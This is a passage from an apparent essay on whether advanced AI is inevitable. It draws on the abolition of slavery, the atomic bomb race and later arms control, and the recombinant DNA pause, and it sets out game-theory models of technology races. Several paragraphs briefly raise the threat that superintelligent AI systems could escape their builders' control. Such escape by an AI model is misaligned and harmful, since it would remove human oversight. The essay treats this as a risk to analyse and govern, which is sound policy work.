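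Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 with *Econocide*, whose title means that Britain had killed a healthy part of its own economy. Using British trade statistics that Williams had also relied on, he showed that West Indian trade rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807. The long decline began only after Parliament had cut off the supply of enslaved Africans. Drescher concluded that public pressure had forced the government to act against the country's economic interest.

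Most historians now accept that Williams was wrong about the decline. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books still objected that Drescher, in his reply, had not explained why so many people at the time believed the West Indies were failing. They may have been thinking of older islands such as Barbados, where profits had fallen, rather than newly conquered Trinidad and Demerara, which had rich, unfarmed land.

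David Eltis, whose book the same review discusses, went further than Drescher and argued that industrial growth made slavery more valuable, because wage earners bought more sugar, coffee, tobacco and cotton cloth. British sugar consumption rose by 80 per cent between 1785 and 1805. Eltis remarked that if Britain had wanted to raise its national income, it should have stationed its anti-slavery patrols off Texas to protect smugglers bringing slaves from Cuba.

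But Eltis also described how industry could have encouraged abolition while slavery was still profitable. In the seventeenth century and much of the eighteenth, British employers and writers thought that only low wages and harsh laws would make the poor work, and some proposed enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century employers had begun to see workers as customers too, who would work harder for things they wanted to buy. Slavery could look backward to people who thought this way, even where it made money. This is a more plausible link between capitalism and abolition than the one Williams proposed, and it leaves open how much the abolitionists achieved by themselves.

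Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slavery in the American South was profitable. They found that buying a slave earned about as much as the best investments in manufacturing, and that slave farms were 35 per cent more efficient than family farms in the North. They saw no sign that economic forces alone would soon have ended slavery. The economist Thomas Weiss recounts how furiously critics received the book. They found errors throughout, especially in its claims about how well owners treated slaves. Fogel and Engerman had estimated from one plantation's records that owners whipped each field hand 0.7 times a year on average. The historian Herbert Gutman calculated from the same records that someone on the plantation was whipped every four or five days.

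The economic findings have held up better. In a 1995 survey of economic historians, nearly everyone agreed that slavery was profitable and viable on the eve of the Civil War. Only about a third disagreed that slave farming was efficient compared with free labour. This does not prove that slavery would still have been profitable in 1930, and the economist Gavin Wright disputed Fogel and Engerman's optimism about its long-run prospects.

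Brown told Wiblin that he knew of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also doubts that machines would have made slavery useless. Owners have used slaves as domestic servants, soldiers and officials, and very often for sex, and a cheaper way to pick cotton would not have replaced any of these uses. The analogy requires a practice that people ended while it was still profitable, and slavery was one.

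### How the British campaign won

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown argues that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue in Britain. Until then slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, and few powerful people had reason to bring it up. In the 1770s American patriots began to blame British merchants for the slave trade, while Britons blamed American planters for owning slaves. Both sides thereby admitted that slavery was shameful. After Britain lost the war, its governing class spent a few years wondering what was wrong with the empire, which gave people with doubts about slavery a chance to raise them.

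In 1787 a small group in London, many of them Quakers, founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. Quakers disliked violence, were uneasy about wealth, and had no fixed doctrine to silence their own dissenters. The society's most important organizer was Thomas Clarkson, an Anglican who worked on almost nothing else until 1807. To make people face what they already knew, the campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and they persuaded many families to stop buying slave-grown sugar. About two-thirds of the men in Manchester who could sign the first petition did so.

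Most of the campaigners had purposes besides abolition. Evangelical Anglicans hoped to make piety fashionable, and Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think this made them insincere. In his view, people rarely act on a moral belief unless it also fits with other things they care about.

Meanwhile, enslaved people were fighting slavery themselves. In 1791 they rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, perhaps the most prosperous slave colony ever. Under Toussaint Louverture and then Jean-Jacques Dessalines they defeated the French, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. No other slave revolt had permanently overthrown a slave society. Elsewhere in the Americas people ran away, killed their owners or formed free settlements in the back country, although they could be mutilated for much lesser offences. Brown told Wiblin it is extraordinary that they rebelled at all, given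 the terror under which they lived.

The French Revolution caused a conservative reaction in Britain that held up the campaign against the slave trade for years. The campaign eventually succeeded partly through luck. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, several politicians who had long opposed the trade came into office for unrelated reasons. Their government lasted about a year, and banning the trade was one of the few things its members could agree on.

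The abolitionists had expected slavery to decline once ships stopped bringing captives, but it did not. They asked for a register of slaves, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and finally immediate freedom. Slaveholders had friends in Parliament and helped write the rules they had to follow. They lost much of that protection in 1832, when electoral reform brought in members more willing to listen to abolitionists. The reform was not intended to end slavery, but a year later Parliament voted to free nearly 800,000 people. It paid their owners £20 million in compensation and made most of the freed people work for those same owners until 1838.

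Nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833, and signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. Support was so one-sided partly because most signers gave up very little. They owned no slaves and knew nobody who did, and opposing slavery let them think well of themselves and their country.

### What suppressing the slave trade cost

After Britain ended its own slave trade, the Royal Navy patrolled for slave ships off Africa and the Americas for about half a century, while British diplomats bribed and threatened other governments into banning the trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. By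 comparison, rich countries' development aid averaged about a third of one per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

The naval, legal and diplomatic work cost only 0.05 per cent of national income a year. Most of the estimate is business that Britain gave up. The slave trade and the goods that British merchants sold to slave traders account for 0.55 per cent, and lost exports to the West Indies for another 0.54. Consumers paid 0.24 per cent in higher sugar prices. The eight items add up to 1.95 per cent, a little more than the published total of 1.8 per cent, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Lost business is harder to measure than a naval budget, because merchants who left the slave trade could use their ships and money elsewhere. So the cost was certainly large, but the published total is only a rough figure.

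In the thirty-five years after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850. This fits the argument from competition, that anyone who gives up a profitable practice alone will lose ground to rivals.

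Yet Britain remained the strongest power in the world, because it did not depend on sugar. At its height, West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of British national income. Britain's example shows that a rich country can lose around 2 per cent of its income every year for decades in a moral cause. But it doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, because neither sugar nor the slave trade gave Britain an overwhelming advantage.

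For a long time the patrols achieved little. Slavers escaped them by sailing under another country's flag, and ships carried an average of 525,000 captives per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Eltis estimated that British pressure prevented about 290,000 people from being shipped, while some 2.25 million still arrived in the half-century before 1860. The trade ended only when the countries that bought captives stopped letting them in. Britain forced Brazil to do this in 1850, after a short war in which British warships attacked vessels in Brazilian waters. It put similar pressure on Cuba until 1867. Kaufmann and Pape estimated that British action accounted for about 80 per cent of the reduction in the trade.

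Britain kept paying for the patrols even though some members of Parliament tried several times to end them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied those votes and found that principled opposition to slavery best explained who supported the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape add that this principle had more to do with Britain than with Africa. The core of the movement was Protestants outside the Church of England who wanted to root out corruption from English life and saw slavery as one part of it. At decisive moments, the main political factions were so evenly matched that one of them needed the abolitionists' support and had to make concessions to get it. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that sympathy for foreigners alone almost never persuades a country to bear such costs.

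### War in the United States and the end in Brazil

American slaveholders had much more to lose than British voters. Enslaved people made up 44 per cent of all wealth in the cotton-growing states in 1859, according to a figure cited in *Betting on Secession* (Calomiris and Pritchett, 2013). The total market value of enslaved people in 1860 was about nine times the country's exports that year, so buying out the owners, as Britain had done, would have been enormously expensive. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery from spreading, eleven Southern states left the Union.

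Calomiris and Pritchett used slave sales in New Orleans to infer what slaveholders expected. Prices fell by about a third from their 1860 peak, starting after Lincoln's nomination and continuing as war broke out. But they fell equally for slaves of all ages and both sexes. If buyers had expected emancipation, prices would have fallen most for children, because a child's value to an owner lay many years ahead. Buyers apparently feared the costs of war but did not expect emancipation without compensation.

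In 1860, enslaved people in the American South were worth more on paper than ever before. Within five years the government had abolished slavery, and nearly 4 million people were freed after a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. At first the North was not fighting to free slaves where slavery already existed, and a quick Southern victory or a negotiated peace would probably have preserved it. Investors with large sums at stake had been confident about the future of slavery, but they misjudged what politicians would do.

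The war also caused a crisis for the cotton industry abroad. Southern exports to Europe fell from 3.8 million bales in 1860 to almost nothing in 1862, and by early 1863 a quarter of the people of Lancashire were on some form of relief. Manufacturers found cotton in India, Egypt and Brazil. After the war, Beckert writes, sharecroppers and peasants grew most of the world's cotton, often in debt to local merchants. The South never regained its place in the cotton market, according to the Michigan Review essay, but PBS's *Why Was Cotton ‘King’?* reports that cotton was still the leading American export as late as 1937. The cotton industry had depended on enslaved workers but survived abolition, which made abolition easier for the rest of the world to accept.

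Cuba ended slavery in 1886, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to do so, in 1888. In both places slavery had flourished until governments acted against it. Brazil's enslaved population had long been shrinking except when ships brought in more people, so the 1850 ban on importing them slowly weakened slavery there. Luís Gama, a former slave and one of the best-known Brazilian opponents of slavery, also turned public opinion against it and pressed for new laws.

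The end of legal slavery did not end forced labour. Brown told Wiblin that in many places practices almost indistinguishable from slavery continued under other names. Britain and other European powers also used their record as abolitionists to justify conquering much of Africa, saying they had come to stamp out slavery.

### How easily abolition might not have happened

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown called the origins of British abolitionism "deeply contingent", referring mainly to the start of the movement. Many people in the eighteenth century disliked slavery, but people rarely organize against something just because they dislike it. Brown compares them with people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. He thinks some law against slavery became far more likely once a movement existed and had kept going for decades, because the campaigners could wait for a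 favourable government.

He told Wiblin that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", given how the world had looked in the eighteenth. He makes a weaker claim in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he says that today's worldwide agreement against slavery was not inevitable, but that he is not calling it unlikely either. He also warns that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

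80,000 Hours offers a simple argument that abolition was not inevitable. Almost every civilization had slavery, but a lasting campaign to ban it began only once. If abolition had been inevitable, several societies would probably have started such campaigns independently. Similar reasoning treats independent inventions of the same technology as evidence that it was inevitable. But Britain was also the first country to industrialize, and it had a literate public used to signing petitions. If those conditions produce abolitionism, they did so the first time they occurred, and British pressure then spread abolition before another country could develop its own campaign independently.

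The timing of abolition and industrialization is hard to dismiss as coincidence. Brown does not dismiss it, but he told Wiblin that historians have not settled how the two were connected. He rejects the theory that people turn against slavery as they grow richer and better educated, because the richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. He finds it somewhat more plausible that extending the vote worked against slaveholders, by bringing in people with enough money to take part in politics but not enough to own slaves. Yet the United States gave the vote to most white men and kept slavery for decades afterwards.

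How contingent abolition was also depends on how long slavery would otherwise have lasted. Brown argues that it could have continued well into the twentieth century. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* suggests that it might never have ended. MacAskill and his colleagues proposed measuring contingency as ΔT / T, which here is the number of years of abolition due to the campaign divided by the total number of years since abolition. British law has banned slavery in the colonies for the 193 years since 1833. If slavery would otherwise have lasted until 1920, a date chosen only as an example, the campaign accounts for 87 of those years, a contingency of 0.45. If slavery would never have ended, the contingency is 1. The historical evidence supports something like the lower figure much better than the higher one, because it concerns nineteenth-century profits and politics and is of little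 use in judging whether slavery would have lasted into the twenty-first century.

Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown and MacAskill explain the contingency of abolition differently. Brown attributes it to the historical moment, because the loss of America created conditions in which a movement could grow. MacAskill puts more weight on what the activists chose to do. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the activists, because people can control their own efforts but not events like the loss of America.

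The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill focuses on moral pioneers and leaves out most of the force used to end slavery. MacAskill writes at length about Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who shamed slaveholders with public stunts in the early eighteenth century, but does not mention Louverture, Dessalines or Lincoln. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was, since many cultures did without it. MacAskill explains that he chose this focus because enslaved people had obvious reasons to resist, whereas it is puzzling that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. That is a fair reason to study the Quakers, but it makes his chapter a poor guide to how slavery ended, because ending it in Haiti and the American South required armies.

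If abolition could have failed, its success is no reason to expect success with AI. Abolition is also a single case, and people remember it because the campaigners won. For every such victory, there may be many practices that most people privately think wrong but nobody has stopped, as Brown's example of meat suggests.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most of the people who voted to end slavery did not own slaves. Where slaveholders held power, they gave up slavery only after a war or under heavy outside pressure. With AI, the people who benefit and the people who are threatened are often the same. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI may use it every day and have a pension invested in the companies that make it. A law against replacing workers would also hurt that person's interests, a risk few British petitioners against slavery faced.

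Abolitionists could also point to people who were already suffering, using the diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, the testimony of former slaves and news of revolts. Opponents of superintelligence have only forecasts, because nobody has built it. The comparison works better for workers who have already lost their jobs to AI. Their losses are far smaller than those of enslaved people, but the public can see these losses, and the workers, unlike enslaved people, can vote.

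In other ways AGI should be easier to stop, because it does not yet exist. By 1860 slavery had shaped the law, wealth and family life of the South for two centuries, and the figures that Williamson and Cain reproduce imply that about 385,000 free men there owned slaves. No one yet owns an AGI, and *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city. Governments would have far fewer people to persuade or compel, but enforcement between countries would be harder. The Royal Navy could search Brazilian ships because Brazil was too weak to prevent it, whereas no country can coerce both the United States and China in that way. Limits on AI would need the consent of both, as limits on nuclear weapons needed the consent of the Soviet Union.

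The greatest difference between the two cases is time. The Brazilian law came 101 years after the founding of the London society. Millions of people lived and died in slavery during that century, but abolition still worked when it came, even though slavery was thousands of years old. If someone builds superintelligence within twenty years and people lose control of it, a later campaign may have no chance. People would have to stop superintelligence before it did the kind of visible harm that persuaded the British public to act.

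## The atomic bomb: how the race began and how the weapons were limited

Governments limited nuclear weapons after two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, but before anyone fought a full nuclear war. People who think countries can restrain AI cite the states that gave up the bomb and the tens of thousands of warheads that the superpowers dismantled. People who think AI is inevitable point out that five powers tried to build the bomb during World War II, and that the Soviet Union tested its own only four years after the United States. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence with the early atomic age.

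### A race against a stalled programme

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, and physicists soon saw that this reaction might be used to make a bomb. Several of them had fled Hitler and feared that he would get it first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many believed that Germany was as much as two years ahead. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt.

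The letter achieved little at first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how a badly run, under-resourced committee held up the American work for about three years. In 1941 British scientists sent it the MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, eventually flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed for a much larger effort.

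Roosevelt approved that effort, which became known as the Manhattan Project, in June 1942. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people. By the end of the war, the United States had spent $1.83 billion on the bomb (about $30 billion in 2016 prices), nearly all of it in the last three years. That was a huge sum for a weapon that might not work, but it equalled only nine days of American war spending.

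The historian James Hershberg, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, points out that in the same month Hitler decided against building a bomb. By the end of 1942, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans thought a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industry around it.

German scientists also wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite could not be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Ord suggests that their samples may have been impure. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that came mainly from one plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They never isolated any plutonium, which reactors produce and which can replace uranium in a bomb. At the end of the war, their half-size reactor in a cave at Haigerloch had not yet sustained a chain reaction.

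In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Richard Rhodes’ Interview*, Rhodes, a historian of the bomb, says the captured German physicists were in an English country house when they heard about Hiroshima. They could hardly believe it, because they thought a bomb would need tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Within a couple of days, their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had worked out roughly the right amount, about 125 pounds.

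An Allied mission code-named Alsos followed the advancing armies, seized documents, uranium and scientists, and found how little Germany had achieved. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The captured uranium confirmed this the following spring. Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States had spied so little on the German programme that had prompted their own.

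By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The war with Japan continued, and many scientists worked seven days a week. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also did not want to tell Congress that he had spent two billion dollars on a weapon that came too late to use.

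### Whether someone else would have built it

The historian Philip Zelikow thinks that without the wartime project the bomb might have come much later, or never. The Hoover Institution's *Why Nations Win or Lose the Technological Race* (2026) summarizes his broader argument that both optimists and pessimists about AI wrongly assume that the technology will determine the outcome. He thinks the outcome depends more on the long and often botched process by which societies reorganize their businesses, jobs and laws around an invention.

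The cost of the bomb supports him. *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that American strategy put the war in Europe first, so officials would have rejected such an expensive project if they had not thought it would help against Germany. They also had little idea of the price. The MAUD report put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than forty times as much. In peacetime, a government that knew the true cost might well have spent the money on something else.

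Rhodes replies that nobody could have kept the physics from spreading. When Hahn published, other physicists repeated his experiment with equipment they already had. If he had missed fission, Rhodes says, someone in Berkeley, Paris or Cambridge would have found it. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer realized within about a week of one another that fission might allow a chain reaction. Research then began in every country with enough nuclear physicists to understand the news.

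That is strong evidence that someone would have discovered how a bomb could work, but Zelikow doubts whether anyone would have paid for the factories. Ord distinguishes "insight", which a few talented people can supply, from "grind", which takes money and labour. Scientific work made up only 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Most of the other programmes never got as far as the grind. Japan's programme had about 100 researchers, and its scientists realized that enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) would take about a third of the country's electricity. The Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff when it restarted in 1943.

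It is still hard to believe that the bomb would never have been built. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges that enriched uranium about fifty times as efficiently as other methods, mostly with existing engineering techniques. The price of a bomb would therefore have fallen until a peacetime government could afford it. A delay of several years, or even a decade, is much easier to defend. The Soviet test of 1949 does not show that the delay would have been shorter, because Soviet scientists had detailed American designs from their spies and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

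A delay could have mattered even if the bomb was certain to come. A bomb first built in the mid-1950s would have arrived in peacetime and after Stalin's death, when the superpowers might have found it easier to agree on controls, though nobody can know whether they would have.

### If we don't, they will

The émigré physicists argued that if they did not build the bomb, Germany would. People now make the same argument about AI companies and about China. It assumes that the rival will try and can succeed in time, and that joining the race will lead to a better result than staying out. In 1939 these assumptions were reasonable, since German scientists had discovered fission and a German monopoly would have been a catastrophe. By the summer of 1942 Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb, but the Americans did not find out for more than two years.

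A rival's plans depend partly on one's own actions, but the argument treats them as fixed. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, describes how German physicists, especially Heisenberg, worried about an American bomb while the refugees worried about a German one. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped appearing in the journals and guessed that the United States was working on a bomb. The Soviet government expanded its programme in 1942, after spies reported that others were building the bomb, and again straight after Hiroshima. Ord reports common estimates that spying alone saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The United States started its project to prevent a German monopoly on the bomb, but the project also helped Stalin get one sooner.

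The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw this second race. In 1944 he proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the two sides could agree on controls. Ord writes that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but that Winston Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. The plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies had already passed on much of the secret, but Ord is unsure whether it would have prevented the Cold War. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, the Americans wanted inspections first, and the talks failed.

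### How governments limited the weapons

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he meant his forecast to describe what would happen if governments did nothing. They did act, so the forecast's failure doesn't show that he misjudged the danger. But nobody knows how many countries would have built a bomb if governments had not acted.

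The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

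Several governments abandoned programmes that were well under way. Sweden stopped work on a bomb in the 1960s and signed the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil, which had each feared the other's programme, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants. South Africa went furthest, building six bombs and then taking them apart. A writer on nuclear history told Lawfare that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons on their territory at around the same time. They had inherited the warheads from the Soviet Union and sent them to Russia.

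These decisions count against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that nobody can stop a technology that gives an overwhelming military advantage. They do not refute it, because many of the countries that refrained, including South Korea and most of Western Europe, relied on American weapons instead, and every great power kept its own bombs. Ukraine gave up its warheads in return for promises about its borders. Russia broke those promises in 2014, which may make other governments less willing to disarm.

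The superpowers came closest to abolishing nuclear weapons in October 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik. They discussed eliminating all their nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its missile defence research to the laboratory during that time, Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement. If either man had given way, they would still have had to win over their own armed forces and allies, and Britain, France and China would have had to disarm too. The meeting prepared the way for a treaty in 1987 that banned a whole class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases.

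Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, since updated) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that there were about 70,300 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 per cent. Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, so treaties were not the only cause. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier, and the number available for use is rising. According to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, the total fell by 144 in a year while the number available for use rose by 141, to 9,745.

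SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks weapons, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has expired. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that all nine nuclear-armed countries intend to keep their weapons indefinitely. Restraint has kept the number of nuclear states low for more than sixty years, but no great power has disarmed.

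### Two race games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, can show why some races are harder to stop than others. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build a dangerous technology, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a country.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
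| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one builds | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2 for the builder, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by building no matter what its rival does. If the rival holds back, the country scores 4 by building instead of 3, and if the rival builds, it scores 1 by building instead of 0. So both build and score 1 each, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

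The stag hunt differs only in that a country that builds alone gets 2, because the weapon endangers its builder. A country whose rival holds back now does better by holding back too, because it gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. A race is also stable, because a country whose rival builds still gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back.

In 1942 some scientists on the American project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Common Dreams, the physicist Arthur Compton recalled thinking that if the danger was real, nobody must ever make these bombs. Hans Bethe and others calculated that this would not happen, and work continued.

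In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on what a country believes about its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Then

Holding back pays 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Building pays 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better if p, the probability that the rival also holds back, is more than one half. The threshold rises if a rival's monopoly would be a disaster. If the payoff for being the only one to hold back is −10 instead of 0, a country needs to be more than 92 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The refugees from Hitler could not be nearly that sure in 1939, so their choice was reasonable even though it rested on a belief that later became false. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the payoff for building is always 1 higher than the payoff for holding back, so trust makes no difference.

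Mistaken beliefs led to another race in the late 1950s, when American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The United States hurried to build its own, and in 1961 it found that the Soviet Union had four while it had about forty. Better intelligence would have been very valuable, but it helps only a country that would hold back if it knew its rival was holding back. The Manhattan Project's continuation after November 1944 is consistent with its leaders thinking that having the bomb alone was an advantage. It is only weak evidence of their motives, because they had already spent most of the money by then.

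Inspections can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because they make cheating pay less. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and inspectors have a chance d of catching a secret project early enough for the other side to build as well. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race and gets 1. A cheat who escapes notice gets 4. On average,

Cheating pays 4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

This is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement as long as d is more than one third. If inspectors catch two cheats out of three, cheating yields 2 on average, the same as building alone in the stag hunt. Mutual restraint is now stable, even though the weapon is as tempting as before. But inspectors must find a project before it gives the cheat a decisive advantage, because after that the other side can no longer respond.

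### Why people dispute the comparison with AI

People who disagree about the dangers of superintelligence also disagree about which of these games describes the race to build it. If the builder can control it, the payoff for building alone may be 4 or much higher, and the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the builder would probably lose control of it, the race is a stag hunt. In the extreme case, where superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a country would gain nothing by building it, even if it expected its rival to do so. But both governments would have to believe this. If one thinks it can control the technology, it will want to build, and the other may then build out of fear.

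Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks give another reason against one country building superintelligence alone, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. In a policy paper, they argue that China would not stand by while the United States pursued exclusive control of superintelligence, and might respond with a cyberattack. The threat of sabotage would make building alone less attractive, as a risk of losing control would. But it could also start a conflict, especially if one side mistook ordinary research for a bid to dominate the other.

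The journalist Sebastian Mallaby draws almost the opposite lesson in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*. He observes that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them, and suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might therefore be stabilizing. In the table's terms, he thinks it is better for both sides to have the technology than for only one to have it. His argument works for weapons that do only what their owners order, but not for AI systems that could escape their owners' control, because a second country building such systems adds another chance of an escape.

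Verification would also work differently for AI. Uranium plants are large, and seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of miles away. Inspectors could find the large data centres needed to train a frontier model, but the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. It is also harder to define what an agreement should ban, because AI becomes more capable by degrees, while a bomb test is a clear threshold. AI also earns money as it develops. Sweden had no commercial sales to lose when it gave up the bomb, but any agreement from talks between the United States and China would have to restrain a technology that companies in both countries sell every day.

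Supporters of a race to superintelligence also look back to the Manhattan Project. Situational Awareness' *V. Parting Thoughts*, which predicts superintelligence before the end of the decade, quotes James Chadwick, a British physicist who helped write the MAUD report. Chadwick realized in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years. He was right that it would work and that someone would build it soon. But the report underestimated the cost by a factor of more than forty, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952.

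Ord thinks the history of the bomb offers useful lessons for AI but not an exact guide, because the world is not in a total war, AI is not only a weapon, and companies are doing most of the work. He does expect AI secrets to leak, as the bomb's did. Despite the secrecy at Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, important ideas reached the Soviet Union within about two months to two years. If AI secrets leak as quickly, the first country to reach superintelligence would have almost no time to make it safe before its rivals caught up. Ord concludes that developers have to work on safety while they make AI more capable, because they cannot count on a lead long enough to do it afterwards.

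## Technologies that governments and scientists held back

Nuclear weapons are one of many technologies that people have tried to limit. In a July 2025 Guardian essay, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that AGI is not inevitable. He was answering people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely wrote that technology results from deliberate human choices, and that people have restrained tempting technologies before. His examples include human cloning, the genetic engineering of babies, nuclear power, and early experiments with recombinant DNA.

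One such example is enough to refute Altman's remark. Barnett and colleagues claim only that nobody can stop a technology with a quick and overwhelming advantage, so refuting them requires an example of a technology that was held back even though people badly wanted it and could not replace it.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to insert genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene, and urged Berg to stop. Mertz gave up the experiment. But in 1973 other researchers, including another of Berg's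 students, put frog genes into bacteria, which suggested that scientists could copy almost any gene this way.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. For genes from animals themselves, the letter asked only for caution. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, yet Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report that scientists universally observed it, though many disagreed with it.

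The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its rules in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the required precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks, where workers showered before leaving. For some experiments researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

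The NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no such power over private companies. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In April 1976, one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech to make drugs with it.

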